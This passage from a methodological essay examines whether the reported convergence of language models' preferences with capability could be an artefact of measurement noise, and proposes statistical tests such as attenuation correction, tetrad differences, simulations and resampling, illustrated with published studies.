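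The same numbers are less discouraging about convergence, which concerns what models have in common. Across instruments, the shares imply an average true correlation between models of 17.9/(17.9 + 2.7), or about 0.87. For a single instrument, the shared part also includes the instrument's own effect on the ranking, and the correlation is (17.9 + 29.7)/(17.9 + 29.7 + 2.7 + 18.6), or about 0.69. These are rough estimates from five models and 15 outcomes, but they suggest that an instrument can make models look either less alike or more alike.

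Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1 70B share a base model and differ only in later training, yet the correlation between their preferences in Hung's study was 0.05. Only 37.1% of Hermes's answers were usable. Hung concludes that the data cannot show whether later training gave Hermes different preferences or its list is mostly noise.

### Does a better option keep its advantage?

If a model prefers an outcome to a rival, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same rival. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test preferences from the 2025 study. They expanded each of 100 outcomes from that study into seven versions, ordered from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed rivals, using 20 answers per pair.

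In one example from the slides for MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, which present the same project, GLM-4.5 chooses between ten minutes of human happiness and saving an alligator. The model became less likely to choose the happiness when the happiness improved from mild to ordinary, and again when it improved from the best the person had ever felt to something even better. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, saving the alligator to ordinary happiness, and ordinary happiness to mild happiness.

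When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared each version with the fixed rivals, only 59.5% of cases had a win rate that never fell as the outcome improved. This share ranged from 10.1% for the GLM-4.5 base model, which had no assistant training, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

This strict test favours models whose win rates tie from one step to the next, because ties pass. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 50% at every step and so get a perfect score. The researchers scored the GLM-4.5 base model from its exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. Yet a curve without reversals fitted its win rates closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.964, one of the highest values in the study. The average over all models was 0.932, which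 suggests that most reversals were small.

The researchers set the temperature to 0, so random sampling probably explains few of the reversals. Quirks in how a model responds to particular pairs or phrases are a more likely cause, and fitting utilities over dozens of pairs averages out many of these quirks. A model can therefore fail this test often and still have a fairly stable overall ranking.

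Coherence scores didn't rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini 54.1%, and GPT-5.4-Nano 25.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2% respectively. This is some evidence that models have firmer preferences than their quick answers show, although reasoning may also create an ordering that wasn't there before. Ajayi and colleagues favour the first explanation because reasoning helped least on the topics where models were least coherent. However, GPT-5.4-Nano, the least coherent of the three GPT-5.4 models, gained the most from reasoning, and GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

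They also argue that noise can't explain the incoherence, because it would affect all topics equally. Without reasoning, models averaged 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. But those averages come from only three and four ladders, respectively. Noise also reverses close comparisons far more often than lopsided ones, so a topic on which models have weak preferences would show more reversals even if the noise were the same across topics.

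## Which tests can tell falling noise from real convergence?

In the invented example, weak models' utilities correlate at 0.24 with one another and strong models' at 0.76. Two accounts fit these numbers equally well. In the noise account, the true correlation is 0.8 for every pair, but weak models have a reliability of 0.3. In the convergence account, weak models have a reliability of 0.8 but a true correlation of 0.3. In both accounts, strong models have a reliability of 0.95 and a true correlation of 0.8.

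One test needs only the correlations. The others need repeated measurements, because the two explanations differ on how much of a weak model's preference list would reappear if researchers measured it again.

### Comparing weak models with strong ones

Compute the average correlation among the weak models, the average among the strong models, and the average between the two groups. If the true correlation is the same for all pairs and errors are independent, these averages are $\rho R_W$, $\rho R_S$ and $\rho\sqrt{R_W R_S}$, where $R_W$ and $R_S$ are the reliabilities of weak and strong models. The correlation between the groups is then the geometric mean of the other two:

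$$r_{WS} = \sqrt{r_{WW}\,r_{SS}}.$$

The reliabilities cancel, so they don't need to be estimated. If noise explains the pattern, the correlation between weak and strong models should be $\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76}$, or about 0.43. A cruder check uses only the order of the correlations. Since strong models are more reliable, weak models should correlate more closely with strong models than with one another. If they don't, noise alone can't explain the pattern.

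| Situation | Weak–weak | Weak–strong | Strong–strong | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise account | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Convergence: each model's private tastes fade | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Convergence: strong models share tastes that weak ones lack | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Weak models share one set of tastes, strong models another | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
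| Noise account, but all pairs' errors correlate at 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

A result that matches the geometric mean can't distinguish noise from fading private tastes, since both give 0.43. This is a serious limitation because overlapping training data, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest as the cause of convergence, could make private tastes fade.

If strong models share tastes that weak ones lack, the correlation between the groups is well below the geometric mean but still above the weak–weak value, so the crude check would miss the difference. If the two groups have different shared tastes, both checks reject the noise account even though the models haven't converged. For example, if the true correlation is 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between them, weak models agree with one another as closely as strong ones do.

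Shared errors can also cause a false alarm, as the last row shows. Measuring the two models under different wordings reduces this risk. Researchers should also leave out pairs from the same family, because these pairs raise the averages within groups and make the correlation between groups look too low.

Spearman used the same reasoning for sets of four variables, in support of his theory that one general ability underlies many mental tests. For two weak models, numbered 1 and 2, and two strong ones, 3 and 4, the tetrad differences are the differences between the products $r_{12}r_{34}$, $r_{13}r_{24}$ and $r_{14}r_{23}$. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) explains that such differences vanish when all four variables depend on one common factor, because each covariance is then the product of the two variables' loadings. In the noise account, a model's loading is $\sqrt{\rho R}$, so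 all three products contain the same four loadings and are equal.

According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), exactly one tetrad difference vanishes if two of the four variables depend on one hidden cause and two on another, but all of them vanish if three variables depend on one cause and only the fourth on the other. To reveal both causes, a group of four must therefore contain two weak and two strong models. In the example with two sets of tastes, $r_{13}r_{24}$ and $r_{14}r_{23}$ are both about 0.05, but $r_{12}r_{34}$ is 0.18. With 500 outcomes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so a single such group could be enough to detect it.

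The 21 models in the 2025 study's similarity matrix form 5,985 groups of four. Testing all of them would produce many false alarms, and the results wouldn't be independent because the groups share models. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* describes a standard correction, which is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. Choosing a few groups in advance, each with one model from each of the four developers, would be better. The usual significance test fails when all the correlations in a tetrad are zero, so it's unsuitable for groups of models that answer almost at random.

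### Adding noise to the strong models

Researchers can also make strong models as unreliable as weak ones and see whether their similarity falls to the same level.

1. Estimate the weak models' reliability from replicates.
2. Discard some of the strong models' answers, or replace some with coin flips.
3. Refit the strong models' utilities and measure their reliability again. Adjust the amount of noise until it matches the weak models' reliability.
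4. Correlate the strong models' new utilities with one another, and average the results over many random repetitions.

In the noise account, the strong models' reliability has to fall to 0.3, which lowers their correlation from 0.76 to 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, the same as for weak models. In the convergence account, their reliability only has to fall to 0.8, and they still correlate at 0.64. This method never divides by a small reliability, so it can't produce the impossible values that attenuation correction sometimes does.

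The amount of added noise may have to be large. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers, lowering reliability from 0.95 to 0.3 means keeping only about one answer in 44. The 717 answers per outcome in the 2025 study would shrink to about 16, perhaps too few for a fit with 1,000 parameters. Coin flips avoid this problem because the number of answers stays the same. If researchers replace a share $\alpha$ of the answers, a choice probability of $p$ becomes

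$$\frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,p.$$

Chawla and colleagues use the same formula for models that sometimes choose at random. To get from 0.95 to 0.3, researchers would have to replace roughly 85% of the answers, assuming the error in the utilities stays about the same size.

A weak model's inconsistencies may follow a pattern, so coin flips don't closely imitate them. The attenuation formula doesn't require the two kinds of noise to be alike, because it depends only on the reliabilities and on whether models share errors. But researchers must measure the weak models' reliability with the right replicates.

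In the earlier example with several sources of noise, a weak model's reliability was 0.65 for repeats of the same prompts but only 0.3 with new pairs and wordings. If researchers match the strong models' reliability to 0.65, the strong models will correlate at 0.52 while the weak models still correlate at 0.24. The researchers will therefore conclude that preferences converged, even if the noise account is correct.

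A fair comparison would add the coin flips while the procedure is still choosing pairs. The 2025 study chose pairs adaptively, so a strong model's existing answers come from pairs that a noisy model might never have faced.

Researchers could also compare models that differ in capability but are about equally reliable. The seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* are candidates, since their held-out accuracies are nearly equal, but researchers would still have to measure their reliability directly. If all seven are strong enough to have converged already, the comparison would reveal little about weaker models.

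### Measuring the weak models more thoroughly

Researchers can remove noise from weak models instead of adding it to strong ones. They repeat the whole measurement several times, average each model's utilities, and see whether the correlations between weak models rise. The table shows the predictions of the two accounts.

| Replicates per weak model | Weak–weak correlation, noise account | Weak–weak correlation, convergence account |
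|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 44 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

Four replicates would be enough to separate the accounts in this example. Researchers can also estimate where the rise would stop. For two equally reliable models with $K$ replicates each,

$$\frac{1}{r_K} = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(1 + \frac{1-R}{R\,K}\right),$$

where $R$ is the reliability of a single replicate. A plot of $1/r_K$ against $1/K$ is a straight line that reaches $1/\rho$ when $1/K$ is zero. In the noise account, the value is 4.17 for one replicate and 1.98 for four. Extending the line to zero gives 1.25, which corresponds to a true correlation of 0.8.

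A smaller version of the test repeats the measurement for only one weak model and compares it with a strong one. With ten replicates, the correlation between the two models would rise from 0.43 to 0.70 under the noise account, but only to 0.47 under the convergence account with fading private tastes.

This is the most direct test of the objection because it changes the noise in the weak models themselves. It's also practical for small open models. Ten replicates of the 2025 procedure would require about 1.8 million short answers per model, and reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly would require far fewer.

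But the repeated measurements have to vary whatever causes the noise. In the example with several sources of noise, asking the same prompts more often would raise the weak models' correlation to at most 0.37. Researchers could mistake that limit for a real difference in preferences.

A flat result is therefore convincing only if the researchers varied pairs and wordings as well as answers. Even then, it doesn't show that weak models have different preferences from one another, because their correlation would also stay near zero if they were indifferent between all the outcomes.

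### Simulating a constant true correlation

A simulation can show how much of the observed trend the measured reliabilities would produce on their own.

1. Estimate each model's reliability.
2. Draw one list of utilities, $g$, that all simulated models share, and a private list, $h_m$, for each model $m$. Give every list a variance of 1.
3. Set each model's true utilities to $\sqrt{\rho}\,g + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,h_m$, so that every pair has a true correlation of $\rho$.
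4. Generate forced-choice answers from these utilities, with enough randomness to reproduce each model's measured reliability.
5. Analyse the answers exactly as in the real study, and record the trend in similarity.
6. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and count how often the simulated trend is at least as steep as the real one.

The corrected correlation between strong models, 0.8 with the invented numbers, is a reasonable choice for $\rho$ because noise affects it least. If weak models have a reliability of 0.3, simulated weak pairs correlate at 0.24, and the gap between weak and strong pairs is 0.52, the same as the observed gap. If their reliability is 0.8, simulated weak pairs correlate at 0.64 and the gap is only 0.12, so noise would account for less than a quarter of the observed gap.

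Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) made a similar comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to test the claim that neural networks' internal representations become more similar as the networks grow. They shuffled one network's inputs relative to another's to remove any real relationship, then recomputed the similarity scores. Unrelated representations still scored above zero, especially in wide networks. Depth inflated the scores further, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

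When Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the convergence others had reported with global measures of similarity largely disappeared, which suggests that part of the earlier trend came from how researchers calculated similarity. Networks still agreed substantially about which inputs were close neighbours.

Shuffling would not help with preferences, because the suspected error here makes weak models look too different, whereas network size made unrelated representations look too similar. Shuffling the outcomes in one utility list would bring its correlation with any other list to about zero, however reliable the lists are, so subtracting that baseline from every pair would leave the trend unchanged. The right comparison is with simulated models that are equally similar at every level of capability.

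Gröger and colleagues also recomputed the exact statistic that other researchers had reported, including the choice of the best-matching layers. A simulation of the 2025 study should likewise recompute the correlation in its plot, using the same overlapping groups of five neighbouring models. It would show how often these groups produce a correlation as strong as −97.6% when the true correlation is constant.

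The simulation depends on accurate estimates of each model's reliability. If the estimates are too high for weak models, the simulated trend will be too flat, and the researchers will overstate the convergence. They can account for uncertainty in the estimates by drawing a new set of plausible reliabilities for each run.

The shape of the noise probably matters less. When Li and Ni replaced bell-curve noise with noise with more extreme values, the mean squared error of the uncorrected correlation stayed at 0.12. Shared errors are a bigger concern because they raise the correlation between weak models in the real data. A simulation without them would predict too steep a trend and could hide real convergence.

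### Regression across many pairs

With many models of different strengths, dividing them into weak and strong groups discards information. Regression can use every pair with a positive correlation. Taking logarithms of the attenuation formula gives, for models $i$ and $j$,

$$\log r_{ij} = \log \rho_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log R_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log R_j.$$

The coefficient of each log reliability is exactly one half, so the regression doesn't have to estimate it. Researchers can subtract half of each model's log reliability from $\log r_{ij}$ and regress the remainder on the pair's average capability. They should also include the difference in capability between the two models, which may affect similarity separately.

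The remainder is −0.22 for both weak and strong pairs in the noise account, giving a slope of zero, while in the convergence account it rises from −1.20 for weak pairs to −0.22 for strong ones. Because the remainder is the log of the corrected correlation, it's least accurate for weak models, and the regression should give their pairs less weight. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports agreements of this kind, corrected for each model's reliability, for how 14 models represent true and false statements. All 91 pairs agree positively, with a mean corrected agreement of 0.798.

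Adding a consistency score, such as the rate of preference cycles, to the regression as an ordinary control variable can make capability look important when it has no effect. Suppose similarity depends only on reliability, and both capability and the consistency score correlate with reliability at 0.9, with unrelated errors. A regression on both would give each a standardized coefficient of about 0.5, because the consistency score measures reliability imperfectly and capability contains some of the information about reliability that the score lacks.

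Controlling for consistency can also hide real convergence if the benchmark measures capability imperfectly. A consistency score that closely follows capability will then absorb some of capability's effect. The estimates also become less precise. If the two predictors correlate at 0.95, their standard errors are about 3.2 times as large as they would be if the predictors were uncorrelated.

Controlling for a closely related predictor can also change a result's meaning. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. One of their measures was semantic distance, the difference in meaning between two models' answers. With capability held fixed, its correlation with shared failures was near zero (−0.019). The correlation became +0.160 when they also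 controlled for a measure of differences in the sequences of text, which correlated with semantic distance at 0.789.

The control left only about 37% of the variation in semantic distance, so Tieman and Markou interpret the positive result as applying only to that part. A regression that held consistency fixed would likewise describe only the part of capability unrelated to consistency. If capability and consistency rise together, little of the convergence that researchers want to explain would remain.

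### Pairs that share a model

Each model appears in 20 of the 210 pairs in the 2025 study's matrix, so the pairs are not independent observations. An ordinary regression doesn't account for this, so its standard errors are usually too small.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used regressions to study how often two models gave the same wrong answer, treating each pair of models as one sample. Its largest dataset had 349 models, which form 60,726 pairs. The paper found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, with standard errors for the accuracy coefficients that round to 0.000. The trend may well be real, but standard errors this small probably exaggerate how precisely 349 models can establish it.

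One remedy is to resample models instead of pairs. Tieman and Markou had 38 models and 703 pairs. They drew 38 models at random, allowing repeats, kept every pair except those that matched a model with itself, and recalculated the result. They repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty interval.

A Mantel test, introduced by Nathan Mantel in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time, uses shuffling instead. A researcher would keep the similarity matrix fixed, shuffle the capability scores among the models, and recalculate the slope thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a slope at least as steep as the real one. Each shuffle changes a model's score in all of its pairs at once, so the test doesn't treat those pairs as independent.

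Mantel tests can still give far too many false positives when the models come in families. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map, as temperature and altitude do. With 50 locations and the strongest spatial patterns, tests designed to give 5% false positives gave 25% to 40%. With 200 locations, the rate reached 55%. A partial Mantel test, which also controls for the distance between locations, did little better.

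Shuffling destroys the spatial pattern in one variable, so the shuffled data no longer resemble the real data. Language models can have a similar pattern, because two models in the same family may be close in both capability and preferences. Shuffling capability scores across families would break up those clusters and could make a coincidence between a few families look like a general trend.

Researchers could leave out one family at a time to see whether the slope depends on any one of them. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) similarly leaves out one organism at a time to avoid the distortions of shuffling. But the 2025 matrix includes only four developers, too few for any statistical method to show reliably that a trend would hold for other developers.

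### Why keeping only decisive comparisons misleads

Discarding the noisy comparisons can also mislead, because it tends to leave the easy ones. A researcher might keep only comparisons in which each model picks the same option in at least 80% of its own answers, and then count how often the two models agree. But models tend to be this consistent when one outcome is much better than the other. Almost any two models will prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike, and that agreement is little evidence of whether they share preferences on harder questions.

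The filter also removes different comparisons for weak and strong models. Suppose every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.5, and strong models' utilities are four times as spread out as weak models'. For strong models, an 80% preference might require a utility gap of half the standard deviation of their utility gaps. Weak models would then need a gap of two standard deviations. The table assumes normally distributed utilities and enough answers to measure the choice probabilities exactly.

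| Comparisons kept | Share kept | Agreement on the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All, weak or strong models | 100% | 67% |
| Decisive for both strong models | 40% | 82% |
| Decisive for both weak models | 0.8% | 99.9% |

Without the filter, pairs of weak models agree in their true preferences as often as pairs of strong models do. The filter makes weak models seem to agree almost perfectly, so models appear to grow apart as they become more capable, which could hide real convergence. Using the same comparisons for every model, chosen before anyone sees the answers, avoids this problem but doesn't remove the noise.

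## What do the published data show?

Nobody appears to have published a version of the 2025 similarity matrix that corrects for each model's reliability. Mazeika and colleagues show the matrix only as a figure and quote none of its 210 similarities in the text. They also don't estimate reliabilities for the 21 models, so readers can't apply the attenuation correction. The geometric-mean test needs only the similarities, but readers would have to read those off the figure.

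The study contains other results relevant to noise, and later work has measured agreement between newer models. Researchers have mostly used the correction to compare models with people.

### Stability checks on two OpenAI models

The 2025 study's robustness checks, described earlier, provide nearly what a correction needs, because each correlation between two versions of the questions estimates a model's reliability. But the checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the results appear as coloured grids.

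The text gives one figure, a correlation above 0.99 between temperature settings. If the researchers collected new answers and chose new pairs at each setting, both models have a reliability of about 0.99 for a fixed wording. Correcting for response noise would then raise the measured similarity between these two models by about 1%.

Each grid also includes a list of random numbers to show that unrelated lists don't correlate highly. The same grids for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, would have been far more informative about the noise objection.

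One check leaves some doubt even about GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked preference questions after increasing amounts of software-engineering text and tracked seven outcomes over ten checkpoints. They describe the drift as minimal, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If those slopes are per checkpoint, the outcome with the steepest slope shifts by about 0.6 in total, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

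Another experiment shows that a fairly small model can learn to answer forced-choice questions predictably. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play six people per question, with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes. Its choices matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% after.

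After training, an eight-billion-parameter model can handle the format well enough to follow a given ordering about nine times in ten. We can't tell from this whether it had a steady ordering of its own before, because the training taught it new values as well as new habits of answering.

### A clue in the power scores

The 2025 study also scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, with separate scores for coercive power, which involves physical force, and non-coercive power. It then correlated each model's utilities with these scores, which were the same for all models, and plotted the correlations against the models' MMLU scores.

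Noise in a model's utilities shrinks these correlations too. Since the power scores are identical for every model, only the model's own reliability varies:

$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{R_u},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the model's true utilities, and any error in the scores themselves lowers $\rho$ equally for all models. Suppose reliability rises from 0.3 in weak models to 0.95 in strong ones, as in the invented example. A constant $\rho$ of 0.5 would then produce an observed correlation of 0.27 in weak models and 0.49 in strong ones.

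For non-coercive power, Mazeika and colleagues found a moderately high correlation across models that neither increases nor decreases with MMLU score. For coercive power, the correlation becomes strongly negative in larger models, although some capable models are exceptions.

Noise alone does not easily explain these two results. Both correlations use the same fitted utilities, so a change in reliability should multiply both by the same factor. If reliability hardly changed, the growing aversion to coercive power is a real change in preferences. If reliability rose steeply, the true correlation with non-coercive power must have weakened by just enough to hide the rise. Either way, weak and strong models differ in what they prefer, as well as in how steadily they answer.

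The argument assumes that models answer about equally reliably on the outcomes that drive the two correlations. If only a few outcomes involve coercive power, small models could be especially erratic on those. The text also gives no uncertainty intervals for either trend. These trends are still the best evidence in the study that noise doesn't explain everything, because they cover weak models as well as strong ones.

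### Consistent answers from simulated politicians

The researchers simulated politicians by adding a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question. The highest correlation was 0.98, between Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, and the lowest was 0.13, between Sanders and Trump. The high correlation limits how much noise can explain the low one.

If errors are independent, two lists can correlate at 0.98 only if the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.96 (0.98 squared). The Sanders list must therefore have a reliability of at least 0.96, even if the Ocasio-Cortez list contains no noise. The Trump list would need a reliability of about 0.03 for noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 between the Sanders and Trump lists to 0.13. A gap that large would be very strange between lists that came from the same kind of simulation.

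The researchers' sample prompt is about general outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness, rather than party policy. So careful respondents can differ widely over a list even if it includes matters on which most people agree.

However, a model told to play a politician may exaggerate that person's views, and the result doesn't explain why weak models differ from one another. The researchers also placed models and politicians on a map based on 150 US policy proposals, using Llama 3.3 70B to play the politicians. Most models sat close together. This result also concerns how similar models are, and the researchers don't break it down by capability in the text.

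### Agreement when models have to do the work

In the later study by Wang and colleagues, models had to carry out whatever they chose. To save money, the researchers cut off answers to the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models weren't told this before they chose. The researchers compared the 20 models in pairs, 190 in all, by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores.

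| What the models rank | Number of items | Median rank correlation | Approximate 95% range for one pair at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 10 | 0.79 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Individual questions | 200 | 0.63 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Job sectors | 9 | 0.53 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| Individual job tasks | 180 | 0.46 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

Wang and colleagues show the pairwise values as coloured grids without intervals. The ranges in the last column come from a standard approximation that treats the items as a random sample. With only nine or ten items, the correlation for any one pair of models is very uncertain.

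Noise probably explains part of the gap in correlations between individual items and groups of items, since a single question or task has only eight or nine answers. Averaging 20 questions makes the standard error about 4.5 times smaller, so correlations should rise. But averaging also removes real disagreements about particular questions, and the published medians don't show how much each effect contributes.

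The figure of 0.63 for individual questions mostly reflects how models rank different types of question, because no model ever chooses between two questions of the same type. The first question of each type is compared only with the first question of every other type, the second only with the second, and so on. This produces 20 separate sets of ten questions, and the fitting procedure gives each set an average of zero.

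Some of the agreement arises because nearly every model prefers "leisure" questions to the other nine types. The researchers generated these questions by taking essays that models had written freely and asking another model what question might have prompted them. If both models in a pair rank this type first, a correlation of 0.79 over all ten types implies 0.71 over the other nine, so the models still agree closely without it.

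### Why do weak models agree with weak models?

Wang and colleagues report that, on the job tasks, weaker models tend to correlate more with other weaker models, and stronger models with other stronger ones. Some pairs have correlations that are near zero or slightly negative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have undergone different kinds of training, or that some preferences emerge only with capability.

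The pure noise account predicts that weak models will agree more with strong models than with one another. Wang and colleagues don't give group averages, so we can't say how far the data depart from this prediction.

Their figures for position bias make the observation more surprising, because they suggest that the weak models' job scores are particularly noisy. On job tasks, the average size of the bias is 378 Elo points among the ten models lowest on the capability index and 108 among the ten highest. On this scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one.

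A strong position bias makes each answer less informative about the tasks. The table shows the effect on a job sector's score, which is based on 160 answers, assuming the tasks are nearly equal in appeal and the other sectors' scores are known.

| Position bias | How often the favoured position wins | Standard error of a sector's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27 points |
| 108 points, the average for the ten highest models | 65% | 29 points |
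| 378 points, the average for the ten lowest models | 90% | 45 points |
| 964 points, Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 220 points |

If the true sector scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, reliability would be about 0.92 in the second row, 0.83 in the third and 0.17 in the last. Estimating the bias separately can't recover the lost information. Noise should therefore lower correlations most among weak models, yet those models reportedly agree with one another more than with strong models.

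Shared developers don't explain the grouping. When the 20 models are split at the middle of the capability ranking, 8 of the 90 pairs within the same half come from the same developer (8.9%), compared with 9 of the 100 pairs that cross the halves (9%).

Reasoning is a more plausible explanation. Seven of the ten lower models answered without a reasoning stage, compared with two of the ten higher ones. Models that choose without reasoning may share habits, and all 20 models faced the same pairs of tasks, so a common reaction to a particular pair would make their errors alike. Such shared errors would raise the correlations most among the noisiest models.

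Wang and colleagues have released their models' answers and the code for fitting the scores, which would be enough to settle much of this. Researchers could split the 20 questions of each type into two groups of ten, score the types separately in each group, and estimate each model's reliability from how closely its two sets of scores agree. They could then correct for unreliability and compare weak and strong models without collecting new answers, although the small number of question types would leave wide margins of error.

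Agreement also depended on what the models were free to do. The researchers let each model write 20 essays on anything it liked, and another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". The models differed more when they had free time with a computer terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, and some weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early. The essays show that models can be very alike outside forced-choice questions, but models that write in a similar style don't necessarily prefer the same outcomes.

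### Correcting comparisons between models and people

Vicidomini's corrected agreements between models, described earlier, concern internal representations of facts. Other applications of the correction to language-model data compare models with people.

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 816 Chinese participants' answers to a 20-item personality questionnaire. The models then role-played each participant to fill in nine other questionnaires on subjects such as anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The researchers calculated how strongly the traits correlated across participants, for both the people and the models.

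The models reproduced the pattern of human correlations but exaggerated their strength. The slope relating Gemini 2.5's correlations to the human ones was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 would typically correspond to a model correlation of about 0.43. All 12 model versions had slopes above 1.

People sometimes answer questionnaires carelessly, and their mood changes from one item to the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that this noise weakens the human correlations, while the models behave like idealized participants without it. They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which in effect treats each item in a scale as a replicate and depends on how closely the items agree. Alpha averaged 0.75 for people and 0.87 for models.

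Correcting the human correlations lowered the slopes for all models to about 1. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If both traits have a reliability of 0.75, the correction divides their correlation by 0.75, and the slope for Gemini 2.5 falls from 1.42 to 1.07.

As with weak and strong models, one group is noisier than the other. Here it is the people, whose traits seem less closely related until the correlations are corrected for noise. Liu and colleagues corrected only the human correlations. Correcting the models' correlations as well, for their reliability of 0.87, would raise the slope again, to about 1.2, so some exaggeration would remain.

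The exaggeration also has a simpler cause. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, and its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. They take this as support for their explanation, but it also shows that a regression exaggerates human correlations even though it has no concept of an idealized person. Its predictions contain only the information in the 20 personality answers. If it predicted both anxiety and resilience from a single trait, the two sets of predictions would correlate perfectly, even if anxiety and resilience were only loosely related in real people.

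Language models that rely on the same 20 answers could exaggerate for this reason too. The slope of about 1 after correction might then be partly a coincidence. When the researchers kept only the 309 participants who answered more slowly, the human correlations were just 8% stronger than in the full sample, well short of the 42% exaggeration. Slow answers are an imperfect sign of attention, though, so noise could still play a larger role.

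### How the choice of scales changes the result

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with a different design and reached a different answer. They used seven questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese students had completed. They gave the model a student's answers to each questionnaire in turn and had it fill in the other six, rather than always starting from personality. Their 14 models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

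For models with at least seven billion parameters, the corrected slopes stayed between 1.19 and 1.39 when the researchers treated each questionnaire as one scale. When they divided the questionnaires into 16 subscales, such as loneliness and agreeableness, the result depended on which subscales they kept.

| Scales included | Number | Average corrected slope | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
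| All subscales | 16 | 0.79 | 0.62–0.92 |
| Subscales with reliability of at least 0.60 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.78–1.05 |
| Subscales with reliability of at least 0.70 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.80–1.05 |
| Subscales with reliability of at least 0.80 | 5 | 1.30 | 1.22–1.36 |
| Whole questionnaires | 7 | 1.26 | 1.19–1.39 |

The models seem to understate the human correlations across all 16 subscales but exaggerate them across the five most reliable ones. The difference comes partly from a short personality questionnaire with two items per trait. Its agreeableness scale had an estimated reliability of only 0.30, compared with 0.92 for peace of mind. Correcting the human correlation between those two for unreliability nearly doubles it, which makes the models' uncorrected figure look small.

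Alpha is a poor measure of reliability for such short scales because it depends on the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, alpha is 0.46 for two items but 0.90 for 20. The short questionnaire's designers intended users to judge its reliability by testing people twice. If alpha understated how repeatable the students' scores were, the correction raised the human correlations too much.

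Hsu and colleagues therefore trust the results from the more reliable scales. That is reasonable, but five subscales provide only ten correlations, and dropping the others changes which traits are studied. That change could explain some of the rise from 0.79 to 1.30. A corrected version of the 2025 matrix would have the same problem, since excluding the least reliable models could change the trend by changing which models remain. Researchers should set the reliability cut-off before they see the results.

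### Do small models know more than they express?

The small models in the same study gave much weaker correlations than people did. For the Qwen models with assistant training, the uncorrected slope was 0.52 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.64 at 3 billion, 1.41 at 7 billion and 1.53 at 14 billion. The researchers always took the most probable option, so random sampling can't explain the low figures.

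Hsu and colleagues then trained a regression on nine of the models, predicting the students' scores from each model's internal activity just before it answered. Correlations between these predictions had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77, and the slopes for the smallest models were nearly as high as those for the largest. Small models therefore appear to contain much the same relationships between traits as large ones but fail to express them in their answers. The noise objection is a very similar claim about preferences.

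Much of this similarity, however, may come from the regression. The researchers tested it on artificial data in which the correct slope was 1. The regression returned slopes close to 1 when the data were clean and about 1.5 when they were very noisy. The researchers used these results to estimate how much the method had inflated each model's slope, then subtracted that amount from the slope's excess over 1.

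The differences ranged from −0.09 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.66 for the 14-billion-parameter one, and they were larger in models whose answers had steeper slopes (correlation 0.88). The adjustment is approximate because each model's noise estimate came from a separate analysis. Still, it removes most of the evidence that small models have a hidden structure as strong as that of large ones.

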